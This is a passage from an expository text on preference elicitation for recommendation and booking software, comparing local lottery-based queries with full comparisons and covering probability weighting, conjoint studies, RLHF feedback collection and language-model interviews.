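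But it can't repair wrong factors, as the two budget flights showed, or make an unfamiliar default easier to imagine. Hui and Boutilier's queries described all three attributes, yet people who had tried the toolbars still seemed to value them differently. A long list may even cause a new problem, because a traveller who reads about the baggage allowance in every question may start to think it should affect the answer. Islam and colleagues cite research in which people tried to use whatever information they were given and assumed it must be relevant.

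A designer should therefore name the conditioning set and any other attribute that people are likely to infer from something that varies in the question. A question about price should name the airline, even if the two don't interact, because people infer something about the airline from a low fare. For seat color, "everything else is the same" is enough.

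## Does the lottery in the question distort the answer?

A local bound query measures utility through a choice under risk, so even a traveller who pictures every flight exactly as described can give a misleading answer. The software treats a 60% chance of the top anchor as worth 60% of the way from the bottom anchor to the top. Most people weigh chances differently, so the software records the wrong local value.

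### The pull of a sure thing

Greg Hines's thesis, *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People chose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and 80% took the certain $3,000. They also chose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. This time, 65% chose the 20% chance of $4,000.

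If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means that

u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000).

The second choice means that 0.25 × u($3,000) < 0.2 × u($4,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives

u($3,000) < 0.8 × u($4,000).

No utilities satisfy both conditions, yet at least 45% of the participants must have made both choices. The second pair of options is the first with every chance divided by four. Because of the certainty effect, people care more about a drop from 100% to 80% than about a drop from 25% to 20%, although both reduce the chance by a fifth. Every local bound query compares a sure option with a lottery, so the effect always favors the sure option.

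### A formula for the weights

To explain such choices, Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, replaced probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than the probability for small chances and lower for the rest. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight of the better outcome in a lottery between two gains:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

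The worse outcome gets the remaining weight, 1 − w(p). If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability and the person follows expected utility. The distortion gets stronger as γ falls.

They estimated γ from 25 graduate students who compared cash lotteries with a series of sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median valuation was $14 for a 5% chance of $100, $36 for a 50% chance and $78 for a 95% chance. The median γ for gains was 0.61, which gives these weights:

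| Stated chance of the better outcome | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 34% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.71 |

The formula can also account for the $3,000 experiment. With γ at 0.61, both majority choices make sense for anyone whose utility for $3,000 is between 61% and 90% of their utility for $4,000.

### A false bound for 7 hours in business

Suppose the traveller in the flight example weighs chances this way. The software again offers 7 hours in business for sure, or a 60% chance of 4 hours in business and a 40% chance of 7 hours in coach, all with no connection. By expected utility, the lottery wins by 0.72 to 0.70. But the 60% chance gets a weight of only 0.47, which makes the lottery feel like

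0.47 × 1.0 + 0.53 × 0.3 = 0.63.

The traveller therefore picks the sure flight, and the software wrongly records that the local value is at least 0.6, when it is 0.571.

More questions don't remove the distortion. If the software halves the range each time, the traveller gives the same five answers as after the earlier misclick: yes at 50% and 75%, then no at 87.5%, 81.25% and 78.125%. With further questions, the estimate settles at 0.754, the chance to which the traveller gives a weight of 0.571.

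Asking again could expose the misclick. But here, if the software checks the yes at 75% by asking about 70%, the traveller sincerely says yes again, and the false bound looks more reliable.

The error can change a booking. Suppose a long delay lowers this traveller's utility by 0.2, and the software uses the correct values for this penalty and the scaling constants. A delayed 4-hour business flight has a utility of 0.8, and a punctual 7-hour one has 0.7. The software estimates the 7-hour flight at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.754 = 0.83 and books it, so the traveller loses 0.1 in utility.

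Sometimes the errors cancel out. The 4-hour business flight with one connection also has a utility of 0.8, but its estimate depends on a lottery question too. The software records a local value of 0.79 instead of 0.6 for business with one connection, so it estimates the flight's utility at 0.90 and correctly ranks it above the 7-hour flight. The weighting also doesn't change the order within a factor, because a better combination always needs a higher chance to match it. It mostly distorts trade-offs between an attribute that the software measured with lotteries and one that it measured some other way.

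The distortion also causes errors in the shortcut that finds the ratio of two scaling constants from an attribute their factors share. When the local values for coach are distorted from 0.71 and 0.60 to 0.90 and 0.79, the software calculates a ratio of 2.1 instead of 1.4.

Reducing the number of attributes doesn't solve the problem, because the question still includes a probability. A standard gamble between the best and worst of all eight flights would put the direct 7-hour business flight at 0.89 instead of 0.70. Anchor bound queries have the same weakness.

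### When the guarantee fails

Hines tested whether the guarantee that comes with minimax regret survives probability weighting. In each test, the software had to pick one of two gambles:

- a chance p of the best outcome, and otherwise an intermediate outcome;
- a chance q of another intermediate outcome, and otherwise the worst.

The software had asked enough standard gamble questions to treat both intermediate utilities as known exactly, so it guaranteed a loss of zero. For each of 81 pairs of p and q, Hines searched for utilities and weights that would break the guarantee, and found them for the 36 pairs where q is larger than p. The loss reached 0.215 for values of γ within one standard deviation of the average, and 0.444 within three.

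These are the worst cases a deliberate search could find, so they don't measure how often real users would lose that much. They show that the software can't guarantee a maximum loss if it assumes lottery answers are accurate.

### Standard gambles disagree with other methods

If people followed expected utility, it wouldn't matter which part of a lottery question they filled in. An interviewer can fix the sure amount and ask for the probability, or fix the probability and ask for the sure amount. *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) compared utility curves from five earlier studies. For results below a target, 16 of the 17 curves from people who named the sure amount showed risk seeking, while 9 of the 11 from people who named the probability showed risk aversion. The studies had different participants, which might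 explain part of the contrast, but the researchers also demonstrated the difference in their own experiments, reported in *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982).

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, checked standard gambles against the trade-off method, explained below, which doesn't depend on how people weigh chances. They used it to find three outcomes for each person, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up that person's utility scale. They then had people value the same outcomes with standard gambles, once for years of life and once for money.

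| Expected answer | Answer predicted by the formula, γ = 0.61 | Average answer, years of life | Average answer, money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

All six averages are too high. Only 20 people answered the standard gambles about years of life, but 14 of them gave answers that were too high on all three, and nobody gave answers that were too low on all three.

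Probability weighting can explain the second and third rows but not the first. The formula overweights small chances, so it predicts answers below 0.25, but people answered far above that. Something else must push the answers up. Wakker and Deneffe mention that the form of the response can create a bias.

One test separates that bias from probability weighting. A person first names the sure amount they consider as good as a given lottery. Later, they see that amount and the same prizes, and name the probability that makes the lottery as good as the sure amount. Whatever weights the person uses, they should name the original probability. Hershey and Schoemaker built their experiments in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985) around this test, and Wakker and Deneffe cite those experiments as evidence that the two methods give systematically different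 results. A local bound query asks for a choice instead of a number, so it may avoid some of this bias.

The starting probability may also matter. Johnson and Schkade found in *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) that showing people an explicit starting number can change both the size and direction of the bias. Software that always begins at 50% could have a similar effect.

People also dislike losses more than they like equal gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, students accepted a 50-50 bet only if the possible gain was about twice the possible loss. A traveller who normally flies 4 hours in coach may regard 7 hours in coach as a loss and avoid the lottery for that reason. Someone used to the worst flight would regard both anchors as acceptable and might answer differently, even with the same utilities. So a familiar default may make this bias stronger, even though it is easier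 to imagine.

### Is the problem risk or difficulty?

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, proposed that many of these patterns are mistakes people make because the task is difficult, and have little to do with risk. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for sure. This mirror pays exactly $2.50, so attitudes to risk can't affect its value. Yet people overvalued and undervalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, often to the same degree. Those who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to show stronger distortions with lotteries.

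In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* (2025), Banki and colleagues re-analysed the data and argued that the match came from the 75% of participants who had made mistakes on comprehension questions. These participants also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies, which suggests that many were confused about what a mirror was. Oprea replied that the result still holds on average among the other 25%, and that the critics greatly overestimated the confusion.

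If difficulty causes the distortion, a simpler question should reduce it, but a local bound query still requires people to combine an amount with a percentage, which was the difficult part of Oprea's tasks. Those tasks were already about as simple as a lottery can be, with one or two amounts of money and no other attributes. A practice round, or a picture of ten seats with six in business class, would be more likely to help than removing the airline from the question.

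Software that books flights should correct the distortion whichever side is right. The traveller will get either the 7-hour flight or the 4-hour one, with no lottery involved, so the software should measure how good the flights are for the traveller, not how they feel about a 60% chance. The dispute matters more when the decision itself is risky, such as choosing between a reliable airline and one that often cancels flights. Then a dislike of risk might be a real preference that the software should respect.

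### A lottery on both sides

Since certainty attracts people, one remedy is to offer no sure option. McCord and de Neufville proposed this in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986). For the traveller, the question could be whether to take

- a 50% chance of 7 hours in business, and otherwise 7 hours in coach, or
- a chance p of 4 hours in business, and otherwise 7 hours in coach.

By expected utility, the traveller is indifferent when p is half the local value, or about 29%. The software doubles p to get 0.571.

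McCord and de Neufville report that experiments support their procedure, but the procedure doesn't remove probability weighting. Under the 1992 formula with γ at 0.61, this traveller would be indifferent at only 17%, because the formula gives small chances too much weight. The software would record 0.34, which is further from the truth than the 0.75 from the ordinary question. If the first lottery had a 90% chance instead of 50%, the software would record 0.53. The designer would have to know which chances work well, which depends on the person's weights.

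*Equal Tails* proposes giving all the options the same range of outcomes. One way to apply this here is to replace the sure flight with a 25% chance of 4 hours in business, a 50% chance of 7 hours in business and a 25% chance of 7 hours in coach. The other option is a lottery between 4 hours in business and 7 hours in coach, with the chance of the better flight somewhere between 25% and 75%. Both options now include the best and the worst flight, so the heavy weights that people give to extreme outcomes affect both. With the same γ, the software would get 0.61, much closer to 0.571. In the experiments, modified versions of two standard methods gave results consistent with the trade-off method. The drawback is that the question now contains five chances instead of two.

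### Making the weights cancel

In the trade-off method, people compare two gambles on the same uncertain event and adjust an amount of money or time. Wakker and Deneffe's version for money was about investments whose returns, in thousands of marks or guilders, depended on an election:

| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | Y |

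Each person named the Y that made the investments equally good. Among the researchers in finance who took part, the average was about 215. If W is the weight that a person gives to a win by candidate 2, then for someone who answers 215

W × [u(215) − u(100)] = (1 − W) × [u(80) − u(10)].

The interviewer then replaced the 100 with the person's own answer and asked again. The new average was about 345. For someone who gives these two answers,

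W × [u(345) − u(215)] = (1 − W) × [u(80) − u(10)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from 100 to 215 must be worth as much as the step from 215 to 345. W cancels, so nobody needs to know its value, and the participants didn't know the candidates' chances.

Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that the method usually takes a few more questions and that its gambles are more complex. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so mistakes carry over. In the experiment on years of life, they had to exclude 13 of 54 participants, although all were students or medical residents. Nine gave incomplete or contradictory answers or couldn't answer at all, and for the other four, no number of years was large enough to balance the last question.

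The trade-off method also needs an outcome that can vary smoothly, such as duration. It can't be applied directly to seat class because there is no seat halfway between coach and business. The software could first ask which duration in business is as good as 4 hours in coach, and then use the method on durations in business, but that would add more questions in which people have to name a number.

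### Hines's procedure

Hines turned the trade-off idea into a procedure for software that tries to reduce regret quickly. It first finds the probability p* at which

w(p*) ÷ w(1 − p*) = 1/2.

The software first uses two trade-off questions to find an outcome z with twice the utility of the best available one. It then asks whether the person prefers a chance p of z or a chance 1 − p of the best available outcome, and adjusts p until the person finds the two about equal. That value of p is p*. For someone who follows expected utility, p* is 1/3, because z has twice the utility and 1/3 is half of 2/3. For someone with γ = 0.61, it is about 24%. In simulations, ten of these choices were almost always enough to find p*.

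After that, the software can find the midpoint between any two utilities. Suppose the worst outcome is $0 and the best is $80. The person names the amount v for which a 76% chance of v is as good as a 24% chance of $80. The 76% chance has twice the weight of the 24% chance, so v has half the utility of $80.

With 50 possible outcomes and 25 decisions, simulated users needed between 10 and 18 of these questions on average before the largest possible regret fell to 0.01, depending on how the software chose the questions. The quickest rule relied on utilities with a regular shape, and it still hadn't finished after 100 questions when Hines gave the users random utilities. Hines left experiments with people for later.

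The full procedure requires amounts that can increase without limit, so it suits money better than flights. But a designer could borrow p* for a local query:

> With no connections, would you rather have a 76% chance of 7 hours in business or a 24% chance of 4 hours in business? Otherwise, you get 7 hours in coach.

Because the weights cancel, a traveller with γ at 0.61 prefers the first option exactly when the local value of 7 hours in business is above one half, so the answer would be correct. Each p* tests only one threshold, so the software would need another p* to find out whether the value is above 0.75. The designer would probably also want to measure p* with amounts of money, but people don't weigh chances the same way in every area. Hines cites a test in which people distorted probabilities more in medical choices than in choices about money.

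### Correcting the answers afterwards

Keeping the question and changing what the software records is much simpler. If the traveller says yes at 60%, the software can record that the local value is at least 0.47, the weight of a 60% chance, instead of at least 0.6. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, worked out corrections like this for cases where an interviewer can't discuss the biases with the person. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the answers from asking for a probability and those from asking for a sure amount.

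But the software has to know the person's weights. Hines uses an average γ of 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For someone with a γ of 0.81, the ordinary questions would settle at 0.61, fairly close to the true 0.571. Correcting that answer with a γ of 0.61 would change it to 0.48, more than doubling the error. Hines also reports that the 1992 formula explains only 39% of the variation in how people depart from neutral weights, and that people distort chances less in fields they know well. A frequent flyer may therefore need less correction than someone booking a first long trip.

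A safer approach is to record only what is true for every plausible γ. If the software allows any γ from 0.61 to 1, a yes at 75% means that the local value is at least 0.57, and a no at 78.125% means that it is below 0.78. The traveller's five distorted answers then give a range that just includes the true value of 0.571. This range is about 0.21 wide instead of 0.03, and asking more questions of this kind would hardly narrow it. The result is much less precise, but the software would no longer guarantee bounds that may be wrong.

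### Leaving the lottery out

Local comparison queries avoid the problem because the traveller has no chances to weigh. But they give the software only a ranking, which is why they stopped being useful in the simulated interviews.

This traveller's order of the four combinations of duration and class would fit a local value of either 0.05 or 0.57 for 7 hours in business. Three extra hours in business would lower the traveller's utility by 0.67 if the value is 0.05, and by 0.3 if it is 0.57. If a long delay lowers utility by 0.5, the software should book the delayed 4-hour flight at 0.05 and the punctual 7-hour flight at 0.57, but no local comparison can show which value is right.

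## When is a comparison of full outcomes the better question?

Once a search has come down to two flights, the software can show both and let the traveller choose. This is a global comparison query, and here the answer also determines which flight to book. Such questions can be worth asking earlier in an interview too.

### What a full comparison offers

People already choose between complete flights on booking sites. Both flights can be real ones, so the traveller doesn't have to imagine an unfamiliar default, and there is no lottery whose probabilities they might distort.

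The answer also has a clear meaning whatever the structure of the traveller's preferences. If the traveller picks one flight over another and makes no mistake, that flight has the higher utility, and the software doesn't need to know which attributes interact. A local answer is reliable only if the assumed factors are right. The earlier traveller, for example, minded the budget airline only in coach, but the software treated class and airline as separate, so it booked the wrong one of two flights with that airline. No local question about the regular airline could have exposed the error. A single choice between the two flights would have exposed it, and the software would have booked the right one even if it couldn't tell what was wrong with its model.

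But a full comparison reveals little about other options. The 225 flights in Braziunas and Boutilier's 2008 example make 25,200 pairs. To apply one answer to the other pairs, the software needs a model of utility, so the choice of factors matters again. Even with the right factors, the answer is harder to use because it limits only a sum of several unknowns, whereas the answer to a local bound query limits one local value. If the traveller prefers a direct 7-hour business flight to a 4-hour coach flight with a connection, the reason could be the seat, the connection or both.

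### The best list to recommend is also the best question

Online shops usually show several products at once. A shop wants to show products the customer is likely to buy, but it might learn more from a list chosen to reveal the customer's taste. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proved that, under certain conditions, the same list is best for both purposes.

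Suppose the list has room for k products. Its value as a recommendation is the average utility of the product the customer picks from it. Its value as a question is the average utility of the product the software recommends after learning the customer's pick, and that recommended product need not be on the list. If customers make no mistakes, the proof takes three steps.

1. Start with any list of k products and use it as a question. For each possible pick, write down what the software would recommend next. These recommendations form a new list.
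2. Let the customer choose from the new list directly. They do at least as well as when the software uses their earlier answer to choose for them. The new list is therefore worth at least as much as a recommendation as the old list is as a question.
3. The best list to recommend is worth at least as much as the new list, and so at least as much as the old list is as a question. Using this best list as a question can't lower its value, because the software can always recommend whatever the customer picked. No other list of k products is therefore a better question.

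A similar proof works for minimax regret. In an example by Viappiani and Boutilier, a product's utility is w times its first feature plus (1 − w) times its second, and the software's only information about w is that it is between 0 and 1.

| Product | First feature | Second feature | Largest regret if recommended alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
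| 3 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Product 5 is the safest single recommendation, although it isn't the best product for any value of w. Product 2 is the next safest. But a customer who has to choose between products 2 and 5 could end up 0.45 short of the best product. With products 1 and 4, the shortfall is at most 0.07, because product 4 suits people who care about the first feature and product 1 suits people who care about the second. Products 1 and 4 also make the best question, because whichever one the customer picks, the software can recommend a product with a regret of at most 0.07, and no other pair guarantees a lower regret. A list of the products that score best individually can therefore be both a poor recommendation and a poor question.

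The result covers only the next question, so a different list might be better as the start of a long interview. It also assumes that the customer wants only one product and that the software already knows the form of the utility function, including any factors. The Bayesian version still holds if each wrong option has the same fixed chance of being picked, although the best list may then have fewer than k products. If mistakes are more likely between similar products, the best list to recommend is only close to the best question. Suppose people pick the worse of two products 27% of the time when the products' utilities differ by d. Under the logistic error model, such mistakes lower the value of any two-product list by at most 0.28d on average.

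Viappiani and Boutilier also point out that, if people answer without mistakes, a list that includes products the customer can't buy is never a better question than the best list of real ones. The same argument applies to a local bound query. The software would book one flight after a yes and might book another after a no. A traveller who chooses directly between those two flights does at least as well. In the earlier example with a direct and a connecting flight, the best local bound query, with a 64% lottery, was worth 0.045 in utility. A direct choice between the two flights would be worth about 0.060 and would leave nothing more to ask.

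So if people answered every question perfectly, local queries would have no advantage for the next decision. They are worth asking only if people find them easier, make fewer mistakes on them, or give answers that are more useful later in the interview.

### How many mistakes can a full comparison afford?

The error rates here are invented, since the real ones are unknown. Suppose people get 5% of local questions wrong and 25% of full comparisons. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the error rate is e, an answer carries

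1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

bits of information. An answer that is always right carries 1 bit, and a coin flip carries none. The local answer carries 0.71 bits and the global one 0.19, so the software would need nearly four full comparisons to learn as much as it does from one local answer.

But some information can be more useful than other information. The next table applies the invented error rates to the direct and connecting flights, again with all local values equally likely at the start. The gain is the average improvement in the utility of the booked flight. Some of the figures in bits are slightly lower than above because the two answers aren't equally likely.

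| Question | Error rate | Information | Gain in utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two meals is better, when both flights serve the same one? | 5% | 0.71 bits | 0 |
| 7 hours in business, or a 50% lottery? | 5% | 0.71 bits | 0.029 |
| 7 hours in business, or a 64% lottery? | 5% | 0.67 bits | 0.035 |
| The direct flight or the connecting flight? | 25% | 0.17 bits | 0.005 |

The question about meals is as informative as any in the table but can't improve the booking. The full comparison gives about a quarter as much information but helps a little. The 50% lottery gives more information than the 64% lottery but is less useful, because 64% is closer to the point where the software should switch flights.

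With these error rates, the local query is clearly better than the full comparison. They would be equally good if the error rate for full comparisons fell to about 11%. The result also depends on which comparisons people get wrong. Suppose they choose at random in the half of cases where the two flights are closest in utility, and correctly in the rest. They still make mistakes 25% of the time, but the full comparison is now worth 0.036, because each mistake loses little utility. If the 5% of mistakes in the local query also occur only in the closest cases, it is worth 0.044, which is about a fifth more than the full comparison instead of seven times as much.

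### Partial and full descriptions of products

Market researchers have compared partial and full descriptions by how well they predict people's choices. Their questions don't involve lotteries.

Pullman, Dodson and Moore (1999), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Methods When There Are Many Attributes*, described national parks using 17 attributes. They randomly assigned people to one of four methods:

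- full profiles with all 17 attributes;
- full profiles with only the eight attributes that the person called most important;
- Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, the computer interview with pairs of partial descriptions;
- a hybrid method.

To the researchers' surprise, the full profiles with 17 attributes predicted choices best, and those with eight attributes came second. This is hard to reconcile with a firm limit of five or six attributes. The methods differed more in how well they measured the importance of each attribute than the appeal of its levels. People apparently couldn't report importance accurately with so many attributes. A local interview has the same weakness, since the software can have every local value right and still have the scaling constants wrong.

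Some people seem to cope with long descriptions. Sawtooth Software's *Testing Alternative Partial Profile Conjoint Methods* draws on a commercial survey with 20 attributes. Its 1,000 highly engaged respondents paid attention to 15.3 attributes on average, though they may not have weighed all of these in every choice. Less engaged people would probably use fewer.

*The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*, a large national study, found that Adaptive Conjoint Analysis predicted choices better than full profiles when people had no warm-up tasks. Someone who hasn't yet thought about a product may need a few small questions before they can judge a complete description. The study's main finding was that models combining answers from different kinds of task consistently predicted choices better than models based on one kind.

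*ACBC vs. Partial Profile CBC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows how partial questions can go wrong. It compared two surveys about smartphones with 14 attributes. In the partial survey, 225 people answered 18 questions, each time choosing one of three phones or none. Only four attributes varied in each question, and the other ten appeared in grey at levels shared by all three phones. In the full survey, 351 people first ruled out features they wouldn't accept, then judged full descriptions one at a time, and finally chose between pairs of the phones they had accepted. The partial survey took six or seven minutes and the full one about ten.

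The phone maker wanted to know whether buyers would prefer more working memory (8 GB, with 128 GB of storage) or more storage (256 GB, with 6 GB of memory). When the two surveys disagreed, it paid for a follow-up study, in which a third party put this choice to 1,378 other people in three groups:

| | More memory | More storage | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted from the partial survey | 46% | 49% | 5% |
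| Predicted from the full survey | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Chosen by the three groups | 70–76% | 14–24% | 1–10% |

In the full survey, the more memory a phone had, the less people wanted extra storage. The partial survey barely detected this interaction. If it varied all attributes equally often, a given pair would vary together in only about one of each person's 18 questions.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to partial descriptions. The full survey adapted to each person and had more respondents, and only its prediction came from a model that included the interaction. Liu and colleagues also concluded afterwards that varying four attributes out of 14 was too few. The question in the follow-up study was itself a local comparison, since it covered only memory and storage. The partial survey's problem was that it seldom varied these two attributes together. A designer who suspected the interaction,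 as the phone maker did from its sales experience, could have put memory and storage in one factor and asked about them directly.

Partial descriptions work best when the designer knows which attributes belong together. Full descriptions are safer when nobody knows this, and they are also better for measuring the attributes' relative importance.

### Whole responses in AI training

Full comparisons are also the usual way to collect human judgements for training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see a prompt and choose between two or more complete responses. The software then looks for a reward function, a score for each response that makes the observed choices likely. It usually assumes that

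probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Comparisons without lotteries can still yield numerical scores, based on how often people choose one response over another. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the scores differ by 1, and if they choose it 88% of the time, the scores differ by 2. But the less consistently people choose, the closer the two scores will be. If people choose inconsistently because the better response is hard to check, the scores will understate how much better it is.

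A choice between two whole responses doesn't reveal whether the winner was more accurate, clearer or just more polite. A designer could instead ask about each quality separately, or use a rubric, which is a list of criteria to judge one by one. This resembles a local query, but the person usually still has to read the whole response, and the other qualities aren't fixed. The software also needs a weight for each criterion. If one response is more accurate and the other is clearer, separate judgements don't determine which is better overall, just as local answers couldn't distinguish Ana from Ben.

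Adding up the scores for each criterion can also fail, because qualities of a text interact. A joke that improves a casual reply may ruin a letter of condolence. A true local query would state the situation and compare versions of one response that differ only in, for example, humor and formality. Software could generate these versions, but someone would first have to decide which qualities to vary.

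Asking about a named quality doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) cites 2025 research in which people had wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often judged differently. Separate criteria are most useful when people can check them and the designer wants to know what to fix, but comparing full outcomes is better when nobody can list all the qualities that matter.

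### Getting people to answer the intended question

Even a full comparison can be ambiguous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people judge short paths in a computer game where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. One path might collect more points while another makes better progress towards the goal. A person who says which path they prefer could be judging the points each path has earned so far or the quality of the decisions, and the software's designers have to assume one or the other.

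The researchers tried to bring people's answers closer to whichever rule the software assumed. When they displayed each path's points, or how far its decisions fell short of the best ones, answers moved towards the corresponding rule. Displaying these values isn't practical in real training, because it requires knowing the reward function in advance. Teaching people a rule also worked, with ten people in each group. In a new game, the training still shifted answers towards the rule about points, but not towards the more demanding rule about decisions. The researchers suspect people were tired.

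Changing the wording is much easier. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly shifted answers towards the rule about points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" produced a small shift that could have been due to chance. These groups had nine people each, so the experiment couldn't reliably detect small effects.

Answers that fit the assumed rule don't always improve what the software learns. People trained to judge by points followed that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. The rule also has to be suitable for learning what people want. Similarly, a practice round for local queries may teach people to hold the other attributes fixed, but the assumed factors may still be wrong.

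The researchers didn't ask about lotteries. One experiment included tunnels with random exits, but people still compared two paths and didn't have to weigh any stated probabilities.

### Letting a language model ask

A language model can ask about preferences without a list of attributes. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025), with 388 people and GPT-4, a model from 2023. The tasks were to predict which articles a person would like, when they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they would consider valid. GPT-4 questioned some participants for up to five minutes, either by making up examples for them to judge, by asking yes-or-no questions, or by asking open-ended ones. Others wrote a description of their preferences or, in the article task, labelled existing articles.

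Afterwards, everyone judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers. For articles and emails, it predicted better after asking open-ended questions than after reading written descriptions. For the moral question, it did about as well either way. People found answering GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. The conversations also raised considerations that people hadn't thought of themselves.

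An open-ended question lets people name an attribute or interaction that the designer missed. A traveller might say, "I don't mind a budget airline if I'm in business class." A local query can't elicit this unless the software already has class and airline in the same factor. But the reply doesn't show how much the traveller minds, and the software can't derive a guaranteed bound from it.

In the email task, complete examples were the only kind of question from GPT-4 that led to significantly better predictions than asking nothing. Whether an address looks valid depends on how its characters combine, which people may notice more easily in an example than in a question about a general rule.

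Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, combine an interview with full comparisons of homes. A language model interviews the user, identifies limits such as a maximum rent, and ranks 12 features by importance. The software turns this ranking into a rough initial estimate of the user's preferences, then asks for 25 choices between two homes. Each time, it picks the pair whose better home has the highest expected utility. Viappiani and Boutilier value a list of two in the same way when people make no mistakes, so the software uses the link between good recommendations and good questions.

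The researchers tested the method on simulated users, mostly played by a language model in the main comparison. Accuracy was the share of pairs of homes that the software put in the right order:

| Method, with users played by a language model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Standard method with fixed initial weights | 0.539 |
| New method, with weights taken directly from the interview | 0.488 |
| New method, with fixed initial weights | 0.605 |
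| New method, with a ranking from the interview | 0.613 |

Guessing would give 0.5. Most of the improvement came from compressing the 12 features into six combined ones, which made learning easier. The interview improved on fixed weights by less than 0.01, well within the margin of error. Asking the language model for exact weights was worse than not holding an interview, which is consistent with the long record of problems with asking for importance weights directly.

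Even the best method put nearly two in five pairs in the wrong order after 25 full comparisons, so the comparisons captured only part of a simulated user's preferences. The researchers leave tests with people to future work. Neither this study nor the one by Li and colleagues uses lotteries or compares its method with local queries.

### Choosing the question

With up to about six attributes, a full comparison is usually the better choice, because it is short and a local bound query would save little reading while adding a lottery. With 20 or 30 attributes, local queries become more attractive, provided the conditioning sets are small. But even then, a full comparison stays short if the options differ in only a few attributes and the screen leaves out the rest.

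Full comparisons are safer if the designer doesn't know the factors. They can also test a model that the software has built from local answers. Suppose the software predicts a traveller's choices between ten pairs of flights that, according to the model, clearly differ in utility. If the model is correct and people make mistakes in 10% of such choices, four or more predictions will be wrong only about 1% of the time. A designer who sees that many wrong predictions should suspect that the factors or the scaling constants are wrong.

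Whether the software needs to measure the strength of preferences depends on the decision. To book one of several flights whose outcomes are certain, it only has to identify the best one, and full comparisons can do that without any numbers. But suppose a standby ticket offers a 60% chance of 4 hours in business and a 40% chance of 7 hours in coach, and the alternative is a confirmed seat for 7 hours in business. A ranking of the three flights isn't enough to choose between the tickets. If this is the only risky choice, the software can ask the user which ticket they prefer. If there are many such tickets with different chances, measuring the utilities with lottery questions is more efficient, after correcting for how people weigh probabilities.

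The stakes determine how much questioning is reasonable. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues) distinguishes services such as film recommendation, where people make many small choices, from one-off decisions that people will spend more time on. Its method for films uses simple attribute questions without lotteries, such as "Do you like science fiction movies?", and learns from other users' data which questions lead to good recommendations. A bad film wastes an evening, and the next choice provides more evidence. A choice of apartment is harder to correct, so it is worth asking more questions and checking the result against real options.

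For an expensive choice from a large catalogue, the software can start with local queries to rule out most of the options and then show a short list of real products. It should choose the products on the list together, as in the example with products 1 and 4, so that the list covers the preferences that still seem possible. The customer can take one of the products, or say which is closest to what they want and continue.
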